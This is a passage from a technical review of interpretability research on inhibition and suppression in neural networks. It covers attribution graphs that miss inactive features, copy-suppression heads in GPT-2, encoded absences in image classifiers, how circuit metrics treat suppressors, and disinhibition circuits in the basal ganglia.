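Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes only active features matter, and that the "can't answer" circuit violates this assumption. A researcher who suspects an inactive feature matters can add it to the graph by hand. At K = 3, adding R would reveal its incoming edges of 4 and −6, which explain why it is inactive. Its outgoing edge would still be 0, so the researcher would have to steer R to find out whether its inactivity matters. Adding features by hand also partly undermines the graph's main advantage, because researchers can otherwise explore a mechanism without starting from a hypothesis.

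Comparing matched prompts, such as the questions about Jordan and Batkin, fills both gaps in the toy circuit because R is active for Batkin and K is active for Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues expect such comparisons to be important in future work, but researchers still have to think of the right prompts to compare.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) keeps the prompt the same and edits the model's weights so that the model completes a fact differently, then compares the graphs from before and after the edit. The comparison shows which features are active in only one graph. But both graphs include only active features, and R would probably be inactive both before and after an edit that made the model say Jordan played tennis.

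Ameisen and colleagues also suggest looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. A researcher would ablate each active feature in turn and record which inactive ones turn on. At K = 3, ablating K raises R from 0 to 4, so the search finds R without a second prompt. For a 20-token prompt with 2,000 active combinations of feature and position, this search would take 2,000 ablations, while activating every inactive combination would take about 600 million runs.

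Arithmetic could replace many of these runs. Removing K's edge from R's total input gives

−2 − (−6) = 4

which is enough to activate R. This calculation covers only direct connections in the local replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues found that changing a feature had reasonably similar effects in the local replacement model and the original one layer later, but that the differences grew over further layers. The search would also find features that turn on because of accidental connections and have no effect on the output, so a researcher would need to check each one.

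Searching for inactive features with strongly negative inputs can miss strongly inhibited ones, because a strong push can almost cancel the inhibition. At K = 2.1, for example, R receives a push of 4 and an inhibition of 4.2, so its input is only −0.2. Bolik and colleagues found that when adjectives made a noun's characteristic features inactive, about 80% of the lost features had inputs near zero and only a few had strongly negative ones.

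### When one ablation is not enough

A search that ablates one feature at a time can miss R in the earlier circuit with two redundant recognition features:

R = max(0, 4 − 2K₁ − 2K₂)

Suppose both features are 2 for Jordan and 0 for Batkin.

| Starting question | Change | R's input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | none | −4 | answer |
| Jordan | K₁ set to 0 | 0 | answer |
| Jordan | both set to 0 | 4 | apology |
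| Batkin | none | 4 | apology |
| Batkin | K₁ set to 2 | 0 | answer |

On the Jordan question, R needs two ablations to become active. Testing every pair among 2,000 active combinations would take about 2 million runs. In the local replacement model, the researcher can skip this search because R's input is a sum of contributions. They can remove the most negative contributions one by one until the input is above the threshold.

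The last row suggests another solution, which is to test both restoring and removing a feature. Restoring K₁ on the Batkin question is enough to release an answer, although removing it on the Jordan question has no effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes earlier work that combines both kinds of test to find redundant paths. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that redundancy hides components from searches that only disrupt a model's normal run.

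*Conditional Co-Ablation* looks for backups by measuring how much the effect of each ablation grows once other components are gone. Ablating K₂ leaves the answer's lead at 5 when K₁ is intact, but lowers it from 5 to −3 when K₁ has already been ablated. However, the researcher has to choose which components to ablate first, and the single ablations would give no reason to choose K₁. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) also accounts for interactions between components when searching for circuits. These methods make redundancy easier to detect, but a search over dictionary features would have many more candidates than a search over attention heads.

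### Weights across many prompts

An attribution graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note this limit in a review of circuit tracing and suggest merging graphs from several prompts. A merged graph for Jordan and Batkin would contain both K and R. But if K is 3 for Jordan and 0 for Batkin, neither original graph has an edge between K and R, so merging alone would not reveal the inhibition.

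Ameisen and colleagues also study the weights between features directly. K's weight to R is −2 whether or not R is active, so inspecting weights seems to avoid the problem. But millions of features share the same activations, so even features that are never active together can have large weights between them. To filter out these accidental weights, the researchers multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

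adjusted weight = weight × average(source × target) ÷ average(target)

*Circuit Insights* (2025) describes this as raising the weight of connections between features that are often active together. For inhibition, it can do the opposite of what a researcher wants. Suppose 70 of 100 questions concern famous names, and K is 0 on the other 30. If K is 1 on the famous names, R is 2 on those and 4 on the rest. The average of K × R is 1.4 and the average of R is 2.6, so the adjusted weight is about −1.1. If K is instead 3 on the famous names, R is 0 on all of them, so K and R are never active together and the adjusted weight is zero. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such filters miss cases in which one feature consistently prevents another from activating.

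A filter could instead count how often the target would have been active without the source. R would have been active on all 70 questions about famous names, so K's average contribution, over all 100 questions, would be

0.7 × 3 × −2 = −4.2

This filter would keep K's inhibition of R but drop an inhibitory weight to a feature that nothing was driving. It could still keep some accidental weights, since unrelated inputs can drive and inhibit the same feature at once.

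Work on image-generating models also suggests that co-activity is a poor guide. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds attribution graphs for these models and identifies suppressor features by their negative edges. Features chosen with the graphs corrected an unwanted colour tendency more often than features chosen by co-activity, and destroyed the pictured object less often. The advantage was limited, since in one model the features chosen with the graphs still destroyed a third of the objects.

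### Inhibition through attention

In Gemma 2, an unfamiliar name can receive less attention, which prevents the model from answering. An attribution graph with frozen attention would include this reduction but not explain it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain why heads attend where they do.

A head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares of its attention. The score depends on pairs of features, one at the current token and one at the earlier token:

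pair's contribution = current feature × earlier feature × weight for the pair

The score is the sum of the contributions from all the pairs, plus terms for constants and errors. A pair with a negative contribution reduces attention. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. It has "concordance" heads that respond when a property fits an object and "discordance" heads that respond when it does not. The features for yellow and banana increased the concordance heads' attention scores and reduced those of the discordance heads. Using red instead of yellow reversed these effects. Reducing a yellow feature and adding a red one in the input to these heads changed the answer to "No".

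This circuit may include double prevention, because yellow inhibits the discordance heads, which could have prevented "Yes". But the experiment changed both kinds of head at once. To isolate double prevention, researchers would need to remove only yellow's inhibition of the discordance heads and check whether the answer changes.

Inhibition can also matter at a token that receives little of the head's attention. Suppose a name and another word would each score 3 and so get half of the attention each. If an inhibitory pair lowers the other word's score to 1, the name's share rises to about 88%, even though no contribution to its own score has changed. Kamath and colleagues can calculate negative contributions at every position, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. An inactive feature also contributes zero to every pair, so their method does not solve the original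 problem of missing features.

### Images that excite and inhibit the same feature

Hamblin and colleagues' work on vision models offers a way to find inhibition that is actually preventing activity. They look for images that both excite and inhibit a feature by adding up the positive and negative contributions separately and checking that both totals are large.

The same approach would help with R. Suppose that texts without a question give R no push:

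| Text | Positive input | Negative input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about Batkin | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Question about Jordan | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| News article about Jordan | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Weather report | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R is inactive on the last three texts. A search for the lowest total would find the news article, where K inhibits R even though nothing is activating R. A search for both a large positive total and a large negative total would find the question about Jordan, where R would have been active without the inhibition.

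Hamblin and colleagues checked whether such contributions add up to roughly the feature's actual value. For most internal layers in several vision models, the summed contributions correlated almost perfectly with the outputs. The correlation was much weaker for contributions from the pixels.

They also show that some computations need inhibition. Consider a feature that should be active when exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is 1. One solution is

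output = max(0, x + y) − 2 × max(0, x + y − 1)

If only x is 1, the feature's output is 1 − 0 = 1. If both inputs are 1, its output is 2 − 2 = 0. An attribution graph would omit the feature in the second case, even though 0 is the correct output.

Hamblin and colleagues studied how interference produces the same pattern by training small networks with 6 to 12 hidden units to calculate the absolute values of six inputs. With 12 units, each input affected only its own output. With fewer units, unrelated inputs also excited and inhibited each output. In the deeper layers of a large vision model, the same images produced large contributions for many different features, which suggests that much of the inhibition there also came from interference.

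### Neurons that encode an absence

An inactive feature can also affect the output by leaving another feature active. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define an encoded absence by comparing the same input with and without a concept. A neuron encodes the concept's absence if

activity with the concept < activity without it

R meets this definition because it is 4 without recognition and 2 when K is 1 on the same question. It also has the two parts Hesse and colleagues use to build such neurons, a negative weight from the concept and a source of positive input. The positive input can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer or a constant.

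Standard methods usually miss half of this arrangement. Attribution on the Batkin question would highlight the question's push on R, but not recognition, because it is absent. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute attributions for a class on inputs from other classes, which they call non-target attribution. On the Jordan question, K contributes −6 to R's input, so attribution can show it. They also search for inputs that minimise a neuron's activity before its threshold is applied, since these should contain whatever inhibits it. For R, this search would find texts with famous names.

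They first tested both methods on a model of motion detection in fruit flies. Some of a fly's neurons respond to rightward motion but not when there is also leftward motion, as there is when a predator approaches. Hesse and colleagues built a small network with two outputs:

first output = rightward − leftward

second output = 0.5 × rightward + 0.5 × leftward

Rightward motion with a strength of 1 gives a first output of 1 and a second output of 0.5. Adding leftward motion of the same strength lowers the first output to 0 and raises the second to 1. Standard attribution and the most activating inputs highlighted only rightward motion for the first output. The two new methods showed that leftward motion inhibits that output.

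In the next experiment, a network learned to detect whether an image contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The "no green pixel" output learned positive weights from red and blue pixels and a negative weight from green ones. Standard methods highlighted the red and blue pixels, which appeared in both kinds of image and did not help to distinguish them. Non-target attribution and minimisation both found the green pixel. Unexpectedly, the other colours also inhibited the "green pixel" output, which shows that a network can encode absences that carry no useful information for its task.

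### Patches that silence neurons

Hesse and colleagues then studied three large models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each late-layer neuron or channel (a group of units that detects the same pattern across an image), they took the 100 images that activated it most. They pasted a small patch into a random corner of each image and measured its average activity.

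| Model | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, pasting in the least activating patches lowered the average by 2.04, compared with 0.30 for random patches, so pasting alone does not explain the drop. The difference shows that a patch associated with low activity in one image can inhibit the same channel in another.

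The least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a neuron meets the definition if a single pattern lowers its activity, even a pattern that no person would recognise. Interference of the kind Hamblin and colleagues describe would also count.

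Some of the patterns look meaningful. In ResNet-50, parts of Leonbergers, another breed of dog, inhibited one channel important for recognising Border Collies. This could help the model tell similar breeds apart. But these are only a few examples, and the researchers chose three patches out of eight for each channel to make the pictures easier to interpret. The full sets included other concepts.

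To test whether inhibition affects an image classifier's answers, researchers took the most important channel for each image and pasted eight of the patches that activate it least around the image's border. This changed 84% of correct classifications, compared with 8% for random patches. But the patches could also have provided evidence for a different class. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activity from increasing, the least activating patches changed only 8.2% of classifications and random ones 3.5%. Inhibition still made a difference, but most of the original effect required some neurons to become more active.

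### A bias that depends on absence

Encoded absences can also undermine attempts to remove a bias. In a public collection of skin images, colourful patches often appear beside benign lesions, so a model can learn to use the patches instead of the lesions. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this pattern by adding a patch to every benign training image and none to the malignant ones.

One common remedy penalises the model during training when the patch contributes to the correct class's score. Only benign images have patches here, so this is always the benign score. But the patch can also affect the decision by lowering the malignant score. If it adds 3 to the benign score and subtracts 3 from the malignant one, removing the first effect still leaves the patch shifting the difference between the scores by 3. Hesse and colleagues therefore added a penalty for the patch's effect on the malignant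 score.

| Training | Patches on benign images | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty on benign score | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty on both scores | 89% | 81% | 59% |

The figures are average accuracies over five training runs. With both penalties, accuracy on images without patches matched the 81% of a model trained without the bias, which Hesse and colleagues take as a sign that their method removes the bias. But some of the bias remains, as the last column shows. The model with both penalties correctly identified 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one. With the penalty on the benign score alone, the figures were 88% and 17%. The researchers also chose the penalty strengths based on accuracy on unbiased data, so the middle column may overstate how accurate the models would be on new data.

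The extra penalty also helped when only half of the training images followed the biased pattern. Accuracy with patches on malignant images was 41% without a correction, 46% with the first penalty alone and 64% with both. In a vision transformer trained on the fully biased data, accuracy was 16%, 56% and 60% respectively, so most of the improvement came from the first penalty.

Computing attributions for both classes roughly doubled the method's computation in the skin experiment, and the amount of computation grows with the number of classes. A concept can't be removed from a natural image without putting something else in its place, so the experiments only approximate the comparison in the definition. A negative attribution alone does not prove that a neuron encodes an absence.

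Hesse and colleagues tested only image classifiers, but they suggest using non-target attribution to find concepts that inhibit a language model's next token. A researcher could look for features that lower the apology's score on thousands of questions that the model answers, and might find recognition this way without having to think of Batkin. At K = 3, the researcher would need to vary K while keeping the question's push at 4. If an attribution method reduced K and the push to zero together, R's input would rise from −2 to 0 without becoming positive, and K would again appear to have no effect.

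## Attention heads and neurons that suppress outputs

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "can't answer" features keep a sport name from ranking first by raising the score of an apology. Other components directly lower the score of the unwanted word. The best-known examples are attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads.

### Heads that lower the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference across all of them is 3.56.

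The researchers looked for heads that directly affect this lead by replacing each head's contribution to the final scores with its contribution on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. Replacing any of three heads reduced the lead a lot. These "name movers" attend to a name and raise its score. Replacing head 10.7 or head 11.10 (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, counting from zero) increased the lead. These "negative name movers" also attend to names, but they lower the score of the name they attend to, which in this task is mostly the correct one.

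Four other heads act earlier, reducing the name movers' attention to the wrong name, "John", so that the name movers copy "Mary" instead. These heads prevent the wrong name from gaining support, whereas a negative name mover subtracts support from a name that already has it.

Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads as the circuit for this task and set all the others to their average values. They then ablated the negative name movers within the circuit.

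| Heads ablated | Average lead of the right name |
|---|---|
| None | 3.10 |
| 10.7 | 3.27 |
| 11.10 | 3.13 |
| Both | 4.07 |

Ablating either head alone changes little, but ablating both adds almost a full point to the lead, so single-head ablations understate the heads' effect.

It seems odd that training would produce heads that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help by making the model's predictions less confident, since confident mistakes incur a high loss in training.

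### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked at what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. They found that it mostly counteracts copying, in three steps. Take the text "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict "love", because that word has already appeared.
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely to come first.

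Some of the evidence comes from the head's weights. One set determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token would put its score among the ten that fall most. Another set determines where the head attends. Given a prediction of a single token, the head would attend most to that token in 95.72% of cases. These calculations use simplified inputs, but the first result roughly holds on real text, where a token the head attended to strongly was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

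To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered those tokens' scores. They then compared the change in the model's predictions with the change from replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its average:

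share explained = 1 − (change with only copy suppression kept ÷ change with the whole contribution replaced)

The share was 76.9% when the researchers measured the change as the difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities. It fell to 45% when they used the absolute change in loss (the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability).

An invented example shows how a head can lower the right answer's score and still be useful. Suppose earlier layers give a repeated word a 90% probability in ten passages, but it is the next word in only six. If there is one alternative each time, the average loss is

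−0.6 ln(0.9) − 0.4 ln(0.1) ≈ 0.98

A suppressor that lowers the probability to 60% reduces the average loss to about 0.67. It makes the prediction worse in six passages out of ten but prevents large losses in the other four. Head 10.7 is similar, in that it harms the prediction on almost as many tokens as it helps. The name task contains only sentences in which the name movers copy the right name, so the head seems only to do harm there.

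McDougall and colleagues also measured calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They report that head 10.7 reduces overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. However, they write that removing the head's direct effect makes the model underconfident, the opposite of what the first result would suggest. They treat better calibration as only one possible reason such heads form. Another is that the heads form to correct crude copying by earlier layers, and better calibration is a side effect.

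### Preventing, double preventing and failing to prevent

The philosophers' terms apply easily to these studies, although the studies do not use them. In the following invented example, other components give "war" a score of 5 and copying gives "love" a score of 6.

| Case | Suppressor's contribution | Score of "love" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor active | −3 | 3 | war |
| Another component inhibits the suppressor | −0.5 | 5.5 | love |
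| Suppressor never becomes active | 0 | 6 | love |

In the first row, the suppressor is a preventer, because "love" would win by 6 to 5 without it. In the second row, the component that inhibits the suppressor is a double preventer. It adds nothing to either score, but ablating it would lower "love" to 3 and let "war" win. In the third row, the suppressor's inactivity is an omission. No component had to inhibit the suppressor, but the output still depends on its inactivity, because "war" would win if it subtracted more than 1 from the score for "love".

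GPT-2 small seems to contain a double preventer. McDougall and colleagues explain that once head 10.7 has lowered a token's score, the token is no longer a strong prediction, so head 11.10 suppresses it less. Head 10.7 therefore suppresses the token directly but also prevents some of head 11.10's suppression. Suppose the score of "love" starts at 6, head 10.7 subtracts 3, and head 11.10 subtracts 0.5 when 10.7 is active but 2 when it is not. The final score is 6 − 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 with both heads and 6 − 2 = 4 without 10.7. Ablating 10.7 raises the score by only 1.5, because it removes the direct suppression of 3 but increases 11.10's suppression by 1.5.

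On the name task, by contrast, the negative name movers usually don't prevent the model from choosing the right name. If the right name scores 8, the wrong name scores 4 and the heads subtract 1 from the right name, the right name still has the higher score, 7 to 4, but its probability falls from about 98% to 95%. The heads therefore made a difference if the effect to explain is the model's confidence, but not if it is the model's choice.

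### Neurons that suppress words or reduce confidence

Individual neurons can also suppress outputs. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compares each neuron's output weights with the direction that raises each token's score. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens, while suppression neurons strongly lower them. In five versions of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common after about the halfway point of the network, and suppression neurons became much more common at the very end. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern. The abstention components in chat models are in a similarly late position. But the weights show only which tokens a neuron can suppress, not whether it suppresses them when they are wrong.

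Entropy neurons reduce confidence without singling out any token. They have large output weights but shift all scores almost equally, which has little direct effect on the probabilities because those depend only on differences between scores. They act instead through layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. When an entropy neuron contributes a large activation, the rescaling shrinks everything else. If the rescaling halves two scores of 4 and 2, their difference falls from 2 to 1, and the first token's probability falls from 88% to 73%.

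In this simple form, an entropy neuron cannot change which token ranks first, so it prevents no output in a model that always picks the highest-scoring token, but it makes the second-ranked token more frequent in a model that samples. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) also describes token-frequency neurons, which move predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency in text. Moving predictions towards those frequencies also makes the model less confident.

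*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests how entropy neurons work by fine-tuning GPT-2 models to run without layer normalisation. In GPT-2 medium, ablating the three main entropy neurons increased the loss before this change but had no effect after it. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034 after the change, though removing normalisation could have affected calibration in other ways.

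Entropy neurons do not seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, before and after post-training.

### A suppressor that develops late

McDougall and colleagues suggested checking saved copies of a model to see whether negative heads form when copying does. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) traced both through the training of three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, using the same name task. Early in training, the models preferred the wrong, repeated name. At its worst, the smallest model chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, even though it was getting better at predicting ordinary text.

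At that point, some of the model's heads were already copying the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name increased the correct name's lead by 0.80. The head that would later suppress the repeated name was almost inactive.

| Smallest model | Attention to the repeated name | Direct effect on its score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 0.9% | −0.03 |
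| 1,000 training steps later | 85% | −1.34 |
| End of training | 93% | −6.22 |

This suppressor lowers the wrong name's score, unlike the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which lower the right name's score. In the fully trained model, replacing the suppressor's output with an average reduced the right name's lead from 3.79 to 1.13.

Dahiya and Blondin then changed only the suppressor's weights in the early model, setting them to their final values. The right name's average lead rose from −0.75 to 0.85, which is 35% of the way to its final value. In the two larger models, the same change closed 68% and 41% of the gap. On the dependence view, the early model's wrong preference depends partly on a missing suppressor. The early model lacked something the head had not yet learned, not just the head's activity on one sentence. This absence is unusual for a finished model but normal at that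 stage, since accuracy also fell below chance in nine other training runs of the smallest model.

Copying was causing errors before the suppressor became active, which fits the theory that suppressors form to correct copying. But Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data could also have produced this order. Researchers could test the theory by delaying copying during training and checking whether suppression is delayed too.

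### Negative contributions on different tasks

Evidence from recent models is limited, since the Pythia models date from 2023. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) studies how Gemma 3 12B, a 2025 Google model, responds when adding a negation to a question makes the original answer wrong. One head helps suppress the original answer. Restoring part of this head's output to its value on the original question raised the original answer's probability by about 14% and lowered the new answer's by about 3%. In an example where the answer changed from "Red" to "Blue", the head suppressed "Red" but promoted words related to black. One head can therefore suppress the original answer while a different head promotes its replacement.

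In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) found suppressors that seem harmful. Wang gave three Pythia models four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule, such as whether the numbers add up to more than 7, and had them label a fifth pair. Wang calls the heads that supported the right label writers and those that opposed it cancellers. Setting the cancellers to zero increased accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and type of rule.

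This is weak evidence that the models would be better off without these heads, because the models could barely do the task, with accuracies of 55% to 61% on a choice between two labels. The same heads can also help on other tasks. When the model had to give antonyms, ablating one group of cancellers lowered the right word's score by 1.56. A negative contribution describes a component's effect on one output in one task, so it is not enough to justify deleting the component.

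### How circuit scores treat suppressors

Researchers often judge a circuit by its faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the model's behaviour when they ablate everything outside it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines

f = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (model's score − score with everything ablated)

The score here is the right answer's lead, and a circuit with f = 1 has the same lead as the full model. The benchmark's two measures combine results from circuits of several sizes. The circuit performance ratio is better when f is higher, and the circuit-model distance is better when f is closer to 1.

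Suppose three components add 3, 2 and 1 to the lead and a suppressor subtracts 3. The model's lead is 3, and it is 0 with everything ablated.

| Components in the circuit | Lead | f | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| +3, +2 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| +3, +2, +1 | 6 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| +3, −3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All four | 3 | 1.00 | 0 |

The third row, which leaves out the suppressor and gives the right answer twice the lead it has in the model, has the best performance ratio. This metric is reasonable for someone who only wants to know what supports the right answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the distance for explaining everything the model does to produce a behaviour, including unwanted behaviour.

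Among circuits with two components, the distance wrongly ranks +3 and +2 above +3 and −3, even though the suppressor's effect is larger in absolute size than that of the +2 component. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises the measure for penalising methods that correctly find negative components. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports small circuits that did worse than a fully corrupted model, probably because the researchers had selected connections by absolute size and so included negative ones.

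As a remedy, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) first chooses a fixed share of the strongest positive connections, then selects the rest by absolute size. This improves the match but means that suppressors are selected later. The signs of the scores can also be unreliable. In GPT-2 on the name task, 9.1% of connections had a positive score on some samples and a negative one on others.

A circuit can closely match the model's score and still omit the suppressors. *The Validation Gap* (2025) accepts a circuit only if it recovers between 99% and 101% of the model's score difference. This rule would exclude the second and third rows but not the first, where a single component matches the model by chance. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without negative or backup heads, and its lead was within 0.1 of the model's, while their full circuit was off by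 0.46.

They therefore also tested completeness by comparing the circuit with the model after removing the same heads from both. In the example, this test would not show that anything is missing from the first row, because removing the component worth 3 leaves a lead of 0 in both the model and the circuit. But copy suppressors respond to what they suppress. If the suppressor instead subtracts half of what the others add, removing that component leaves the model with (2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.5 and the circuit with 0, and this difference shows that the circuit is missing something. The simpler circuit for GPT-2 small did poorly on this test, although its lack of backup heads could also explain that.

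Reporting support and suppression separately is more informative than reporting only their combined effect. In the smallest model that Han-yu Wang tested, on one type of rule, ablating eight writers lowered the correct label's advantage by 0.25, and ablating six cancellers raised it by 0.29. Ablating all fourteen changed it by almost exactly zero, so a researcher who tested them only as a group would have concluded that they did nothing.

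## Disinhibition in the brain and how experiments test it

Brains also contain cells that act by inhibiting inhibitory cells. Neuroscientists have closely studied two such circuits, one in the basal ganglia and one in the cortex. They manipulate these circuits with drugs, lesions and light, much as researchers manipulate language models with ablation and steering.

### Releasing movement

The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain that help control movement. In the simplest account, they work through this chain, where an arrow stands for excitation and a bar for inhibition:

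cortex → striatum ⊣ output neurons ⊣ thalamus and superior colliculus

Signals from the cortex enter the basal ganglia through the striatum. Many of the output neurons are in the substantia nigra pars reticulata (SNr). They inhibit the thalamus, which passes signals back to the cortex, and the superior colliculus, which helps control eye movements. Output neurons fire constantly, at about 60 spikes a second in a resting monkey according to *Neural activity during a simple reaching task in macaques*, so they keep inhibiting their targets unless something stops them. When striatal neurons fire, they inhibit the output neurons and so release the targets from inhibition. *Cognitive-motor interactions of the basal ganglia in development* cites Chevalier and Deniau for this account. The striatum plays the role of K in the toy circuit, and the output neurons play the role of R, except that they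 inhibit their targets directly instead of outvoting them.

Some of the main evidence comes from eye movements. According to *Modeling Saccadic Action Selection*, Hikosaka and Wurtz found that the SNr lifts its inhibition from a specific location at the time of a movement. This pause might accompany the movement without causing it, so experimenters also disrupted the SNr or its connection to the colliculus. *Working memory, attention, and salience in active inference* reports that these disruptions made it harder to keep the gaze fixed and increased spontaneous eye movements.

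Drugs can also act on the cells that receive the inhibition. SNr neurons inhibit other neurons by releasing the chemical GABA, which muscimol mimics and bicuculline blocks. *Cortical regulation of dopaminergic neurons* reports that injecting bicuculline into the colliculus raised its neurons' baseline firing. The neurons then responded to a flash of light, and their response to a pulse in the cortex became larger and longer. But bicuculline blocks inhibition from every source, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of inhibition from the SNr.

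Optogenetics is more selective, because experimenters add a light-sensitive protein to one type of cell and can then activate or silence those cells with light. Kravitz, Freeze and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation of parkinsonian motor behaviors by optogenetic control of basal ganglia circuitry*, activated two sets of striatal cells in mice. Cells of the direct pathway inhibit the SNr, as in the chain above, while cells of the indirect pathway increase its activity by a longer route. In anaesthetised mice, activating the direct pathway reduced the firing of the SNr neurons that responded (8 of 10) to an average of 8.6% of baseline. Activating the indirect pathway raised the firing of those that responded (4 of 11) to an average of 162%.

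In awake mice, activating the direct pathway reduced freezing and increased walking, and activating the indirect pathway did the opposite. Neither changed the animals' gait. Kravitz and colleagues also tested ten mice that had lost dopamine in part of the striatum, a model of Parkinson's disease. Activating the direct pathway returned their movement to its level before the dopamine loss.

These results show that movement depends on striatal activity, but they do not show which disinhibited target it depends on. *Motor thalamus supports striatum-driven reinforcement* found that walking driven by the basal ganglia depended on a locomotor region in the midbrain and not on the motor thalamus.

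A stricter test of disinhibition restores the preventer while the double preventer is active. *The External Globus Pallidus is a Basal Ganglia Output Hub*, a preprint, reports that stimulating indirect-pathway cells evoked walking, and that activating the inhibitory neurons downstream at the same time blocked it. This resembles raising K while holding R at its original level. But if the experimenters drove the inhibitory neurons above their normal rate, that might have blocked walking from any cause. The evoked walking also conflicts with the simple account of the two pathways, since stimulating indirect-pathway cells made the mice in the 2010 study freeze.

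### Output neurons that fire more during movement

Recent studies have found that many SNr neurons fire faster when an animal moves. If pauses in the SNr release movement, one might expect most of its neurons to slow down instead.

Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber (2025), in *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements*, recorded 646 SNr neurons in 17 mice that were reaching for food pellets. They divided the task into nine time windows and found that 72% of the neurons slowed down in at least one window and 88% sped up in at least one. Many did both, for example pausing while the mouse reached and firing faster while it handled the food. Falasconi and colleagues conclude that a single neuron releases one movement and suppresses others. Yoshida and Hikosaka (2025), in *Contribution of glutamatergic projections to neurons in the nonhuman primate substantia nigra*,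 report a similar pattern in monkeys, whose SNr neurons facilitated a movement by slowing down and suppressed one by speeding up.

Falasconi and colleagues then used light to excite SNr neurons just after a cue to press a lever. The mice rarely pressed it until the effect on firing wore off. In the seven mice whose neurons they recorded, longer increases in firing went with longer delays in pressing (R² = 0.89). When mice pressed the lever despite the light, the neurons that normally paused still did so. This supports the claim that movement needs the pauses, although the researchers could not target only the neurons that pause.

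The preprint *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time* (Ruan and Yin, 2026) reports almost the opposite. Average SNr activity rose while mice reached for water. Using light to silence the SNr suppressed reaching, and even a 12.5-millisecond pause could interrupt a reach under way. Exciting the SNr made the mice move faster without reducing their success.

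SNr neurons also inhibit each other, so silencing some of them could excite others. To check this, Ruan and Yin used a drug-activated receptor to inhibit the population more broadly. The mice moved more slowly, but they were as successful as before and made more attempts. This is better evidence that SNr activity affects speed than that reaching requires it. Ruan and Yin also cannot rule out that SNr neurons inhibit other inhibitory neurons downstream. In that case, faster firing could release movement through one more step of disinhibition.

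Surgery provides another reason to doubt that the circuit works as a simple gate on movement. *Revisiting the "Paradox of Stereotaxic Surgery"* (Magnusson and Leventhal, 2021) points out that destroying part of the globus pallidus, another output region, improves disorders of too much movement as well as disorders of too little. If the region simply held movement back, destroying part of it should release movement and make disorders of too much movement worse.

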